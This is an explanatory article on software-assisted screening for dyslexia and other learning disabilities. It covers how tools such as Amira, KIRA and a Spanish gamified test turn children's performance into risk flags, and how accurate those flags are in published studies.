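# Human-in-the-loop decision support for learning-disability screening

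## What does a screening flag say about a child?

In human-in-the-loop decision support for learning-disability screening, software checks many children for signs of a learning disability and a person decides what to do about each result. The software may listen to a child read aloud, time the child's answers to short questions or track the child's eyes across a line of text. If the result crosses a set threshold, the software produces a flag, which marks the child as at risk. A teacher, school psychologist or clinician (the "human in the loop") then looks more closely at the child and makes the decision.

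Most of these tools look for reading trouble. A flag means only that the child did poorly on a few short tasks, and that children who do poorly on those tasks are more likely than others to struggle with reading later. Determining whether the child has dyslexia takes more time, evidence and training.

### The conditions

A learning disability is a lasting difficulty in learning to read, write or do mathematics that poor teaching or general intellectual disability does not explain. Dyslexia, the most common, affects spelling and the accuracy and fluency of word reading. Dysgraphia affects writing, and dyscalculia affects number and arithmetic. In Britain "learning disability" usually means intellectual disability, and professionals there tend to call dyslexia a "specific learning difficulty". Most of the screening laws and much of the research come from the United States, where the phrase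 has the narrower meaning given above.

American special-education law puts all of these conditions in one category, "specific learning disability". Some schools took this as a reason to avoid the individual names. Georgan (2026), in *Analyzing state dyslexia legislation through the lens of oral language*, reports that federal officials wrote to schools in 2015 to confirm that the law allows them to use the words dyslexia, dyscalculia and dysgraphia.

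Learning disabilities overlap with each other and with related conditions. According to Georgan, about half of children with developmental language disorder, a lifelong difficulty in understanding and using spoken language, also have dyslexia. So a child flagged by a reading tool may have dyslexia, a language disorder, both or neither.

### A line on a continuum

Reading skill varies continuously, like height. Most children are near the middle of the range, fewer are at either end, and no gap separates ordinary weak reading from dyslexia. The International Dyslexia Association's *2025 Dyslexia Definition Project* (2025) states this explicitly and leaves the choice of a cut-off to practitioners, researchers and policymakers. *Prevalence of risk for dyslexia, risk for dyscalculia, and their comorbidity* reports that an international expert panel also viewed dyslexia as a continuum. Children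 at the bottom of the range have a real and persistent difficulty, but any cut-off is partly a convention, and two children on either side of it may read almost equally well.

The association revised its definition, which most states recognize, in October 2025. The 2002 version described the underlying difficulty as "often unexpected in relation to other cognitive abilities". That phrase lent support to the discrepancy model, in which an evaluator looks for a gap between a child's IQ and the child's reading. The association dropped it on the grounds that general intelligence has little bearing on the nature of a child's word-reading difficulty or on how the child responds to teaching. The new criterion is whether the difficulty persists under instruction that works for the child's peers. The association chose a comparison with classmates because it feared that using national norms would lead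 to large shares of the children in weak schools being labeled as disabled.

*What a New Dyslexia Definition Could Mean for Schools* (Schwartz, 2025) reports a disagreement over whether to identify dyslexia by the gap between a child's reading and IQ. Bennett Shaywitz of the Yale Center for Dyslexia and Creativity argues that the gap is needed to identify gifted children with dyslexia, who can pass a reading test while reading far below what they could manage with help. Charles Haynes, who co-chaired the committee behind the new definition, answers that people with below-average IQs have much the same word-reading and spelling difficulties as everyone else, and that a rule based on the gap leaves many of them undiagnosed. Either approach misses some children the other would catch. Haynes's concern seems more pressing for most of the children a screening tool is likely to flag, because they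 read poorly in absolute terms.

The argument has legal stakes. In the 2019–20 school year, 40 states let districts use the discrepancy model. *Federal 'Science of Reading' Bill Advances* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved a bill that would make dyslexia its own category in federal disability law. The bill still described dyslexia as "unexpected" when Schwartz wrote about the definition in November 2025, and Haynes called that wording a mistake.

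### How many children have dyslexia?

Published estimates of the prevalence of dyslexia range from under 4 percent to 20 percent. The best single figure is probably 7.1 percent, the pooled estimate in *Prevalence of Developmental Dyslexia in Primary School Children*, a meta-analysis of studies up to June 2021. Its estimates were 9.2 percent for boys and 4.7 percent for girls. An Italian national study, *The lost children*, found a prevalence of 3.5 percent among nearly 10,000 children aged eight to ten. Sparks (2024), in *3 New Studies to Know on Screening Students for Dyslexia*, gives the widely repeated figure of one American child in five, but for "a reading disability like dyslexia", which may include more than dyslexia.

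Much of the spread comes from the cutoff researchers use to define a reading disorder. *Oral Language Deficits in Familial Dyslexia* pools studies of children who are at high risk because a close relative has reading problems. In these studies, 53 percent of the children met the criterion for a reading disorder when researchers set it above the 10th percentile, and 34 percent did when they set it below.

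Prevalence estimates also depend on method. The Italian team screened children twice at school and counted only those whose diagnosis a specialist centre then confirmed. Such a three-stage procedure can be expected to give a lower figure than a single test. The meta-analysis found no significant difference in prevalence between regular and irregular spelling systems, so it does not support attributing the Italian figure to Italian spelling, which is far more regular than English.

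The share of children a tool flags is a separate quantity. In *A narrative systematic review of school-based screening tools for dyslexia among students*, Bakhti, Fonseka and colleagues (2025) found 16 studies using 17 different tools, in which 3.1 to 33.0 percent of children screened positive. They could not tell whether the variety of tools was necessary or reflected different definitions of dyslexia.

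### Screening, monitoring and full evaluation

Screening is a brief check of many children to find those who need a closer look. It has to be quick and cheap because every child in the class takes it. *Screening for Dyslexia* (Petscher, Fien and colleagues, 2019) states that schools should not use the results to diagnose anyone. Progress monitoring uses short, repeated measurements to see whether a child who is getting extra teaching is catching up. In a full evaluation, qualified people assess the child using several sources of information, which can lead to a diagnosis or to eligibility for special education.

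Tennessee schools screen pupils three times a year. Under the process that the Tennessee Center for the Study and Treatment of Dyslexia (2024) outlines for parents, a school would place a six-year-old in a small group for extra teaching in the skills she lacks if she scored below the 25th percentile on the reading screener. Staff may also give her short tests of skills that dyslexia tends to affect, such as hearing the separate sounds in words, sounding out, rapid naming and spelling. They track her progress, and if she catches up, she returns to ordinary lessons. Otherwise she gets more intensive teaching, and if that also fails, the school may refer her for a full evaluation.

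The girl can start the extra teaching before anyone decides whether she is dyslexic, so the flag is useful even though it isn't a diagnosis. A child who scores above the 25th percentile, and so isn't flagged, can still get the dyslexia-specific tests if a parent or teacher is worried. Schools are not allowed to use the extra teaching as a reason to delay or refuse an evaluation.

### Right and wrong flags

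A tool's cut score is the score at which it starts to flag children. Researchers measure how accurate the flags are by comparing them with a reference standard, the test or assessment treated as correct. This comparison places every child in one of four groups.

| | Has the condition, by the reference standard | Does not have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool flags the child** | True positive: a correct flag | False positive: a false alarm |
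| **Tool does not flag the child** | False negative: a missed child | True negative: a correct all-clear |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of children with the condition whom the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of children without the condition whom the tool does not flag.
- The base rate is the share of all the screened children who have the condition.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged children who have the condition.

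Parents who have just heard about a flag want to know the positive predictive value, but publishers of screening tools more often advertise sensitivity and specificity. Positive predictive value can differ greatly from both because it also depends on the base rate.

"The condition" in the table may not be dyslexia. The reference standard may be a full evaluation or a reading test at the end of the school year. If it is the reading test, a flag predicts only a low score on that test. Siebert, Gomez and colleagues point out in *California's Adoption of Reading Difficulties Risk Screening* that screeners generally predict reading difficulty of any kind, and they advise teachers to check their own tool's documentation before drawing conclusions.

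An accurate general reading score can also miss a child with dyslexia. An official at Hawaiʻi's education department explained in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *'Every kid is different'* (2026) that a dyslexia-sensitive screener needs specific items on the sounds of language, which some general screeners lack. Most of the state's elementary schools had a dyslexia-sensitive screener, but fewer than 20 percent gave it to every child from kindergarten to third grade.

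No cut score eliminates both missed children and false alarms, which are flags on children who don't need help. On a test where low scores mean weak reading, raising the cut score catches more of the children who need help but also produces more false alarms. Petscher and colleagues treat a false alarm mainly as a waste of resources, since the child gets unneeded teaching or testing. They consider it more serious to miss a child, who may then go without help during the years when it does the most good. Developers of screeners tend to agree, so Siebert and colleagues tell schools to expect that some flagged children will not need extra help.

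### Why schools screen early, and why they want software to do it

Children who start kindergarten behind in reading and mathematics are unlikely to catch up by third grade, according to research covered in *Kindergartners' Math and Reading Scores Can Predict Their 3rd Grade Performance* (Schwartz, 2026). Sparks describes a study that followed more than 300 people from the start of school in the early 1980s. Their reading in first grade, and especially their growth in reading over the first five years, was strongly linked to how well they read at 42. Only about a third of those with dyslexia had ever received extra help. Yet Siebert and colleagues write that schools often fail to notice dyslexia until third grade, when it is harder to remedy.

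This evidence shows that early reading predicts later reading, but not that a flag changes the outcome. The outcome depends on the teaching that follows, so early screening is worthwhile where the extra teaching is good. Petscher and colleagues are confident that early intervention reduces reading problems. But a 2015 federal evaluation, which Schwartz cites in the article on the new definition, found that first-graders who received reading interventions did worse than similar children who received none.

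State legislatures have mostly made up their minds. Georgan counts 49 states with some law on dyslexia; Hawaiʻi was the exception, and in April 2026 its legislators were considering a screening bill. How many states actually require screening is harder to pin down:

| Count | Date | States |
|---|---|---|
| Petscher and colleagues: laws that include universal screening for dyslexia risk | 2019 | 21 |
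| Sparks: "some kind of dyslexia assessment" in the early grades | January 2024 | 46 |
| Schwartz: schools must screen for dyslexia in early elementary school | November 2025 | 34 |

The last two counts probably differ because they used different criteria, with the higher one including looser requirements. It is unlikely that a dozen states repealed their laws in between. By the stricter and more recent count, the common claim that more than 40 states require dyslexia screening is too high. The number is still changing. In March 2026, Wyoming adopted annual dyslexia screening for children below third grade, according to Wyoming Public Media's *New laws establish a statewide literacy program* (2026).

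Mathematics is following some way behind. *Which States Are Overhauling Math Education?* (Blad, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 states with new laws or policies on mathematics teaching since 2022. Some of them, such as Alabama's, include regular mathematics screening.

These mandates create a lot of work. From the 2027–28 school year, Michigan's schools must screen every child from kindergarten to third grade three times a year, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan schools anticipate new dyslexia and literacy law* (2026). If a one-to-one test takes ten minutes, testing a class of 25 takes more than four hours each round and more than twelve hours a year, and someone has to teach the other children during that time. Among the obstacles states have faced, Siebert and colleagues list lost teaching time, the cost of substitute teachers and the difficulty of finding staff who can test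 in languages other than English.

Software can ease some of this by giving the same tasks to a whole class wearing headphones and scoring every child immediately and in the same way. All four screeners that California approved in December 2024 are available in digital form, though they differ in whether a child takes them alone or with the class. A full evaluation still needs a specialist's time, and a tool that flags more children can lengthen the wait for one.

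### Who the human is

The classroom teacher is usually the first to see a flag. A teacher can change how a child is taught, ask for further tests and refer the child for evaluation, but cannot diagnose dyslexia. Reading specialists give follow-up tests, run small groups and judge whether a child is responding. In some schools, they or trained assistants also do the screening.

A school psychologist can test a child individually and interpret the results. In the United States, though, a team that includes the parents decides whether the child is eligible for special education. A speech-language pathologist can assess the spoken-language problems that often accompany dyslexia. Outside the school, a clinical psychologist or other licensed clinician can make a diagnosis. The school must consider that diagnosis, but it does not by itself entitle the child to special education. The exact powers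 vary by state.

Evaluators need information that a screening score does not contain. The panel in the National Center on Improving Literacy's *Explaining IDA's New Definition of Dyslexia* (2026) wants them to ask whether the difficulty has persisted despite suitable teaching, and how the child's circumstances have affected the chance to learn. A child who has changed schools three times in two years may get the same flag as a classmate who has had steady, competent teaching. The panel warns against ruling out dyslexia because of disrupted schooling, since a child can have both.

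## How does a tool turn a child's performance into a flag?

Software arrives at a flag in two steps. It first scores what the child did, such as whether she read "spring" correctly or how many seconds she took to name a grid of colors. It then combines those scores into a prediction about her reading and compares the result with a cut score. It is easy to mistake a vendor's evidence about one step for evidence about the other. Software that scores speech as well as a trained teacher may still predict badly if it gives children the wrong tasks or weights the scores poorly.

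Scoring mistakes carry over into the prediction. If the software marks a correctly read word as wrong, the child looks like a slightly weaker reader, and no one can tell from the label "at risk" where the apparent weakness came from.

### Scoring speech against a known answer

Amira ISIP Assess, a screener in use across the United States, collects most of its answers through a microphone. The child sits at a laptop or tablet, and an animated character gives instructions and an example before each task. In first grade the standard set of tasks takes 20 to 25 minutes, according to Amira Learning's *Amira ISIP Assess and Amira Evaluar User Manual* for the 2026–27 school year. The tasks include:

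- Rapid naming: the child names a long series of familiar things, such as colors or numbers, as fast as she can. The software records her speed and accuracy.
- Letter sounds: the child sees a letter and says its sound. For vowels, several answers count as correct.
- Blending: a person in a video says the sounds of a word one by one, and the child works out the word.
- Nonsense words: the child reads made-up words such as "fum". She can't have memorized them, so she has to sound them out.
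- Passage reading: the child reads a text aloud, usually for between 90 seconds and four minutes.

If the passage is too hard for the child, the software switches to text from the grade below after about a minute. If a first grader can't manage the kindergarten text either, the passage ends and the child gets the status "Early Reader".

In the reading tasks, the software has the right answer in advance, so it only has to check whether the child's speech matches "fum". This is easier than transcribing speech, where she could have said any of thousands of words. Amira Learning trained its Reading Error Detection model to do this on more than 10,000 hours of children's reading that specialists had marked up. The hard part is separating misreadings from differences in accent, dialect and speech development. For example, a six-year-old who says "wed" for "red" may have read the word correctly.

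Amira Learning reports that the model agrees with expert scorers 96 percent of the time, but that figure covers only the first step. When the model can't score a recording, the company's staff check it within three business days. Other recordings go to the teacher, who should listen and decide whether the child needs to retake the test.

### From answers to an estimate of ability

A plain count of right answers would treat "cup" and "quickly" as equally hard. Item response theory, a family of statistical models common in educational testing, avoids this by placing children and questions on the same scale. Amira's version has two numbers for each question, as Amira Learning's *Amira ISIP Assess Technical Guide* for 2025–26 explains. The probability that a child answers correctly is

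$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the child's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker readers. A child whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly.

If a word has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5, a child with an ability of 0 has an 18 percent chance of reading it correctly, and a child with an ability of 2 has an 82 percent chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances would be 38 and 62 percent, and their answers would be much weaker evidence of which child reads better.

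The company estimated these numbers from trial data. Its main study, in early 2025, covered 55,720 children from kindergarten to fifth grade, and each question now in use has at least 5,000 responses.

To score a new child, the software estimates her ability from her answers. It starts with an assumption about what ability is typical for her grade, then calculates how well each of 201 ability levels, from −5 to 5, fits both that assumption and her answers. The estimate is the average of these levels, weighted by how well each one fits.

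Two children in different grades can therefore give identical answers and get different estimates. The difference shrinks as they answer more questions. Suppose each child gets half the questions right, and every question has middling difficulty and a discrimination of 1.5. If the starting assumptions for their grades are one unit apart, their estimates will differ by roughly a quarter of a unit after six questions, but by less than a tenth after twenty.

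Amira can end a task once the margin of error in its estimate is small enough, or after a run of wrong answers. It may also give extra questions to a child who lands on the cut score for dyslexia risk, where a small error can change the result. More questions reduce the effect of luck, such as a good guess or a moment's inattention, but they do little to correct a consistent fault. If the software keeps misjudging a child's speech, it will make the same mistakes on extra spoken questions.

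### From scores to a risk level

Amira combines the ability estimate, the child's rapid-naming speed and the number of words she reads correctly per minute into an overall reading score. Amira Learning weighted each part by how well it predicted end-of-year reading, and passage reading counts for more in the higher grades. The score is a grade level, so 2.5 means halfway through second grade.

To find a cut score, the company tried the 10th, 20th and 30th percentiles of its national norms. It checked how well each one identified the children who scored below the 20th percentile on a separate reading test, MAP Growth, at the end of the year. The 30th percentile did best. For a second grader in the fall, that is a score of 1.71. A flag on this measure therefore predicts a low MAP Growth score, not dyslexia.

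A second score, the Dyslexia Risk Indicator, is meant to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, including dyslexia. It draws on the skills that the International Dyslexia Association recommends checking in each grade, including rapid naming. Higher scores mean more risk, and a child who scores 30 or more is labeled "At Risk". The guide's description of the indicator gives no formula or weights. A score of 30 should not be read as a 30 percent chance of dyslexia.

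The 2026–27 manual also mentions a risk index with three levels: low, some and high. These probably correspond to the bands in EPS Learning's *Reading Assistant Metrics*, a help page for a reading program that uses Amira:

| Label | Kindergarten and younger | Grades 1–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Below 30 | Below 30 |
| At risk, weaker signals | 30–33 | 30–36 |
| At risk, stronger signals | Above 33 | Above 36 |

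A state can also set its own rule that combines several scores. Under the Nebraska Department of Education's *Amira Threshold Levels* (2025), a child in kindergarten or first grade counts as at risk if either of two Amira scores crosses its threshold, and in second and third grade any one of three scores is enough. If each of three scores flagged 20 percent of children, the combined rule would flag between 20 and 60 percent, depending on how often the scores flagged the same children.

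A score of −1 on the risk scale means that the child took the test but gave the software too little information to rate their risk, as EPS Learning's *Reading Assistant Using the Dyslexia Report to View Student Risk Levels* explains. It can be mistaken for the lowest possible risk, since 0 is the bottom of the scale. Children who get this score are typically still learning their letters and sounds, and some of them may need help the most.

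### One misread word

A second grader sees the word "spring" alone on the screen and says "sping". The laptop's microphone records her and a little of what the child at the next desk is saying. The model compares the recording with "spring" and marks her answer wrong. She may have misread the word, or she may have read it correctly and dropped the *r* when saying it, as some young children do.

One more wrong answer lowers her ability estimate slightly. If she has answered twenty questions, all of average difficulty for her grade and with a discrimination of 1.5, and would otherwise have had ten right, her estimate falls by about 0.12 of the standard deviation that the software assumes within a grade. This changes her result only if she was already close to a cut score. But if the software wrongly marked down four words because of the noise or her pronunciation, her estimate would fall by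 about half a standard deviation, enough to change the result for many more children.

If she had made the same mistake in the passage, her words correct per minute would have been one lower. Either way, the error can affect her overall score. If her dyslexia risk score goes from 29 to 30, her label in the teacher's report changes from "Low Risk" to "At Risk".

Her teacher can check some of this. The child's progress report lists the stories and test passages she has read, each with a transcript and a recording. The teacher can listen for the *r* herself and overrule the software's scoring. But because the list covers stories and passages, it is less help with a word the child read in isolation. The teacher also cannot check how the software weighed the scores to reach 30.

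Published formulas need checking too. Amira Learning's guide gives a formula for prosody, the rhythm and expression of a child's reading, in which more pauses per minute raise the score, although the same page treats frequent pauses as a sign of trouble. A second definition further down lowers the score as pauses increase, and the software probably uses something like that one. Prosody is not a listed component of the overall reading score, so the error may not affect any flags, but a district that relied on the printed formula would score prosody incorrectly.

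### KIRA's two pathways

Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues (2026) complain in *KIRA* that commercial reading tools, including Amira, do not disclose how their speech recognition works or how it performs on standard tests. Their system, built at the University of California, Berkeley, is much more open. It also looks for a kind of error that word-level scoring can miss. If a child reads "dog" with the wrong vowel, a speech recognizer may still return "dog", and the word is scored as correct.

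KIRA analyzes each passage twice. The first pathway transcribes the recording and aligns the transcript with the passage. It counts passage words absent from the transcript as missing and transcript words absent from the passage as extra. When a missing word and an extra word are adjacent, the software treats them as a single misreading.

The second pathway estimates every 20 milliseconds which phoneme, or individual speech sound, the child is producing. It then compares the resulting string with the expected one and labels each difference as a substitution, deletion or insertion. If it recovers fewer than 60 percent of a word's phonemes, it sets the word aside as low-confidence so that bad audio doesn't count as a reading error. If it recovers none, it counts the word as skipped.

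For single words, KIRA uses only the phoneme pathway. Because some children sound a word out ("th-th-the"), it also searches within the recording for the cleanest continuous match. Its error measure depends on how the mouth forms each sound, so saying *p* for *b* counts as a smaller error than saying *k* for *b*.

The team built both pathways by training existing speech models further on recordings of children. On 3,027 test recordings, word errors fell from 13.88 to 8.84 per 100 words, and phoneme errors from 41.66 to 23.00 per 100 phonemes. The phoneme error rate is still high for a system whose main advantage is detail about individual sounds, so some of the mistakes that KIRA attributes to a child will be recognition errors by the system.

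Another weakness of the phoneme training is that the team generated the phoneme labels automatically from the written words, instead of having experts transcribe the sounds each child made. These labels give the standard pronunciation whatever the child said, so a model that learns from them may be drawn toward the expected sounds and miss some of the errors it is meant to find. Dong and colleagues plan to compare the model's output with expert labels, which would show whether this happens.

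The teacher sees the passage as a colored grid and can click on a word to compare the expected phonemes with those the software detected. An optional setting sends the results to a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o-mini, which writes a plain-language summary. This is convenient but adds another possible source of error.

KIRA reports scores and errors but doesn't assign a risk level, so it performs only the first of the two steps. A school that wanted flags from it would have to find a cut score and show that the score predicted an outcome.

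### A game and a trained classifier

Some tools don't record speech. *Predicting risk of dyslexia with an online gamified test* (Rello, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2020) describes a 15-minute test in Spanish with 32 questions for children aged seven to 17. In the early questions, a child hears the name of a letter or the sound of a syllable and has to pick it out from similar ones as fast as possible, as in Whac-A-Mole. Later questions ask the child to find spelling mistakes, rearrange letters into a word or type a made-up word from dictation. The researchers based some questions on writing mistakes made by people with dyslexia.

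The software records six measures for each of the 32 questions, such as the number of clicks, correct answers and wrong answers, for a total of 192. Four facts about the child bring the total to 196: sex, age, whether Spanish is the only native language, and whether the child has ever failed a language subject at school.

Clicks are easier to score than speech, but click counts can still be misleading. In one question, children had to split a run of letters into words. Some clicked and others dragged the mouse, so the counts partly reflected how they understood the controls. The team dropped the question from a later version.

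For the second step, the team used a random forest, a common machine-learning method made up of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the measures, such as whether the child made more than three errors on question 5. The software built the trees using data from 392 children with a professional diagnosis of dyslexia and 3,252 without one. The trees differ slightly because each was built from a different random selection of the data. A new child's measures go through all 200 trees, and each tree votes for or against dyslexia.

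Rello and colleagues set the threshold at 0.24, so about 48 votes out of 200 are enough for a flag. They chose that level to make the rates of missed children and false alarms roughly equal. Requiring a simple majority would have missed too many children, because so few of those in the study had dyslexia. This threshold applies to only one version of the test. When the team adapted the questions to three age groups and moved them to a tablet, the thresholds were 0.255, 0.230 and 0.155, from youngest to oldest.

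A psychologist can judge whether the questions are sensible. It is harder to follow how the tool reached one child's result, because that result depends on 200 trees that may each use different measures. The test also can't report how severe a child's difficulties are.

### Eyes, pens and numbers

Before this test, machine-learning work on dyslexia usually used eye-tracking data, according to Rello and colleagues. A camera records where the child is looking many times a second as she reads. Software divides the recording into fixations, when the eye rests on a word, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Struggling readers tend to have longer and more frequent fixations, shorter saccades and more returns to earlier words. A classifier learns which combinations of these features are typical of children with dyslexia.

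The same pattern appears when any child reads a text that is too hard for her, so it shows that she is struggling, but not why. Scoring errors come from the equipment. For example, if the child shifts in her seat, the software may place her gaze on the wrong line. If a tool offers a replay, a clinician can see which words slowed the child down, but not why the classifier scored her above the threshold.

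Handwriting tools use either a photograph of the page or a tablet that records the pen as it moves. A photograph shows spelling, spacing and the shape of letters. A tablet can also record speed, pressure and the time the pen spends in the air between strokes, which may reveal hesitation that the finished page does not show. A specialist can examine these measures one by one. Tools that feed the whole image into a neural network are harder to inspect, because the network forms its own features and few of them have names. Some tools highlight the parts of the page that most affected the result, but the highlighting does not show whether a word mattered because of its spelling, its slant or a smudge.

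Mathematics screeners can follow the same design, with tasks such as comparing quantities, placing numbers on a line or doing simple sums. Askisi-MD, a screener for mathematics difficulties, ranks its tasks by how much each influences its prediction. Such rankings are easy to misread, even though they look like the explanation a teacher would want.

### What a feature ranking shows about a child

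This kind of ranking is called feature importance, where a feature is any piece of information used in the prediction. In Rello and colleagues' ranking for their test, the two most important features were the child's sex and whether the child had failed a language subject. Neither measures what the child did during the test, and two children with the same answers could get different results because one is a boy and the other a girl.

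A history of failing language classes probably separated the two groups partly because of how the researchers chose them. The children without dyslexia had to have no language problems in their school records. Gender's high ranking is puzzling because the gap between the groups was small: 54.8 percent of the children with dyslexia were boys, against 50.3 percent of the others.

The order also changes with how the features are grouped, even though the model is the same. The facts about the child came 23rd out of 33 when the team added up the features for each question and treated those facts as one more entry, but last by a wide margin when it grouped features by type.

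A feature with a low rank can still be useful. Accuracy fell from about 80 percent with the full test to 70.9 percent with only the top seven questions and the facts about the child. When several tasks measure much the same skill, its importance is split among them, so each task can look less important than the skill is.

These rankings describe the model's behavior across thousands of children. The questions on letter names ranked highest, but a particular girl may have answered all of them correctly and crossed the threshold because of her spelling. Other methods explain one child's score by estimating how much each feature raised or lowered it. That is more useful to a teacher, but it explains the software's output, not the child's difficulty. If slow answers on a number task raised a boy's score, he may have trouble with numbers, or he may be careful, tired or unused to the touchscreen.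 The explanation would look the same in each case. His teacher can find out more by giving him a few similar problems on paper, without a time limit.

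## How accurate are the flags?

Machine-learning tools for detecting learning disabilities typically classify 75 to 88 percent of people correctly in published studies. They probably do worse in an ordinary classroom, but it is hard to say by how much because few researchers have tested a finished tool on new children at a new school.

The meta-analysis *Identification and Classification of Learning Disabilities Using Machine Learning Approaches* (Ahmed, 2026) pooled results from 41 studies containing 331 models. Some models used answers to tasks such as blending sounds, and others used handwriting, typing, eye movements or brain recordings. Pooled accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the algorithm.

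A district can't count on matching any particular figure in that range. Even for the best algorithms, results varied widely between studies, and factors such as grade level and type of data left much of the variation unexplained. The studies also tested about eight models each on average, and when researchers highlight the best of several models tested on the same children, part of its lead is usually due to chance.

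### Why accuracy is a poor measure

Accuracy here means the share of all children whom a tool classifies correctly. In a school of 1,000 children, 100 of whom have dyslexia, a tool that never flags anyone is 90 percent accurate because it correctly clears the other 900, but it misses every child with dyslexia. A tool that flags 80 of the 100 and clears 720 of the 900 is only 80 percent accurate, but far more useful.

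Reporting sensitivity and specificity together avoids this problem. Another option is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen child with the condition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen child without it. A coin toss would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1.

Huber, Reich and Jäger (2026), in *Fixation Sequences as Time Series*, looked for dyslexia in the eye movements of people reading Danish. They chose the AUC because their two groups were unequal in size. Their models improved when they added measures of the shape of the eye's path, which reflect movements such as doubling back within a line. A drawback of the AUC for schools is that it summarizes performance over every possible cut score, while a school uses only one.

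### Conventional tests as a yardstick

Schools screened for dyslexia long before they had speech recognition, so the older tests and checklists give software something to beat. The evidence on them is thin too. Of the 16 studies that Bakhti and colleagues reviewed, 11 reported neither sensitivity nor specificity. Four of the others gave these figures:

| Tool | Children in the study | Sensitivity | Specificity |
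|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong behavior checklist, ages 6–14 | 1,063 | 86% | 33% |
| Hong Kong behavior checklist, ages 11–15 | 947 | 86% | 81% |
| Combined tests of sounds, naming, letters, vocabulary and reading, United States | 945 | 89% | 67% |
| Dyslexia Marker Test for Children, Norway, ages 6–12 | 1,100 | 90.6% | 70% |

The tools can't be ranked from these rows, because the studies covered different languages and ages, and Bakhti and colleagues did not formally assess the studies' risk of bias. The rows do show that high sensitivity means little by itself. The first checklist flagged two-thirds of the children without dyslexia. Flagging two-thirds of all pupils at random would have given the same specificity and a sensitivity of 67 percent.

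### The Spanish game, counted child by child

The 15-minute Spanish computer game is one of the better-documented newer tools because Rello and colleagues published the full counts. Their model flagged 316 of the 392 participants with a professional diagnosis of dyslexia, a sensitivity of 80.6 percent, and cleared 2,568 of the 3,252 others, a specificity of 79.0 percent. This makes it roughly as accurate as the conventional tests.

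Across all 3,644 participants, the model was right 79.1 percent of the time. As the team points out, a model that flagged no one would have been right 89.2 percent of the time.

By the paper's own counts, 316 out of 1,000 flagged children had dyslexia, or 32 percent. The paper nevertheless gives a "precision" of 79.3 percent, which is easy to misread because precision is another name for positive predictive value, the share of flagged children who have dyslexia. The higher figure matches the result of giving the two groups equal weight, as if half the children had dyslexia. Precision figures from studies that recruit equal numbers of children with and without dyslexia are misleading for the same reason.

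The choice of participants probably also made the model look more accurate. The team found children with dyslexia through specialist centers and associations. It required comparison children to have no language problems on record, which excluded many children who read poorly for other reasons and are the hardest to classify. Suppose a tool clears 79 percent of children who read well but only 40 percent of poor readers without dyslexia. If these poor readers make up 15 percent of the children without dyslexia, specificity across the whole school drops to 73 percent.

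A later analysis of the same data gives some idea of how much the recruitment mattered. In *NEUROCOG-DysNet*, Sudha and Murali (2026) built a far more complex system, with 258 new features and a combination of seven models, but it raised the AUC only slightly, from the original's 0.873 to 0.892. When they removed the four background facts about the child, the AUC fell to 0.795.

Because of the recruitment rule, the question about failing a language subject probably accounts for much of that drop. In a whole school, some children without dyslexia will also have failed a language subject, so the answer will be less informative.

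Both teams used cross-validation. They divided the data into parts, trained the model on all but one, tested it on the part left out, and repeated this until every part had been left out once. Using a stricter version, Sudha and Murali found that their AUC was too high by only about 0.011. This is good evidence that the model had not just memorized its training data. Cross-validation can't detect a problem with the recruitment, because every part of the data came from the same recruitment.

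### Younger children and a different device

The game did worst with the youngest participants, who are the closest in age to the children American schools screen. Its sensitivity was 69.8 percent at ages seven and eight, compared with 82.0 percent at ages nine to 11.

Rello and colleagues tested the later tablet versions on 1,395 new participants. Sensitivity was 78.1 percent for the oldest group, 75.8 percent for the middle group and 72.2 percent for seven- and eight-year-olds. They report having less training data for the tablet versions, so they evidently trained new models. The results therefore show that the approach can work on another device, but not how the original model performs on new children.

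The tablet version's reported specificity of 64.6 percent for the youngest group, ages seven and eight, must be wrong, because overall accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, and the reported accuracy of 61.2 percent is below both. Two column headings in the table are probably swapped. Switching them makes the numbers for all three age groups consistent and gives a specificity of 50.3 percent for the youngest group. If that correction is right, the tablet version flagged about half of the children aged seven and eight who did not have dyslexia.

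By 2020, people had taken the public version of the test more than 200,000 times, and it flagged 51 percent of them. Rello and colleagues consider this rate realistic because they assume that only people with learning problems, about a fifth of the population, take the test. Half of that group is about 10 percent of the population, which is close to the usual estimates of how common dyslexia is.

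But this calculation treats every flag as a case of dyslexia. If only 20 percent of users had dyslexia and sensitivity stayed at 81 percent, a specificity of about 56 percent would produce the same share of flags. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires evaluating a sample of users for dyslexia, including some the test did not flag.

### Seven students out of eight

Some impressive percentages come from studies of very few people. Materazzini, Morciano and colleagues (2025), in *Combine Virtual Reality and Machine-Learning to Identify the Presence of Dyslexia*, tested 80 university students, 40 in Italy and 40 in Spain. Half of each group had a current dyslexia certificate from a neuropsychologist. The students wore a headset and silently read a text that told them to press colored buttons, select a word and repeat words aloud. They also filled in a ten-item self-esteem questionnaire.

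The models used four inputs: reading time, reading errors, time spent on the questionnaire and self-esteem score. Accuracy was 87.5 percent for the Italians, 66.6 percent for the Spaniards and 75.0 percent for all participants combined.

The team trained its models on 80 percent of the students and tested them on the rest, about eight people per country. An accuracy of 87.5 percent therefore means that the model classified seven of eight students correctly. By the usual 95 percent margin of error, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 47 percent to nearly 100 percent. The Spanish result isn't possible with eight people but would fit four out of six, so the team may have dropped some incomplete records.

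In the training phase, which involved more students, the best models scored 77.1 percent for the Italians and 75.2 percent for the Spaniards, so the results are not good evidence that the method suits Italian better than Spanish. The models also seem to have relied mostly on speed. Italian students with dyslexia took 306 seconds on average to finish the reading test and the others took 200, while the two groups made nearly the same number of errors. The models might well flag a slow but otherwise typical reader.

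### How test answers leak into training

Eye-tracking studies report the highest accuracy. *AI-enabled eye-movement and emerging multimodal frameworks for precision dyslexia screening* (Dutta, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies, 14 of which built prediction models. Reported accuracy mostly fell between 80 and 95 percent and in some cases approached 99 percent. The reviewers advise caution about the top of that range.

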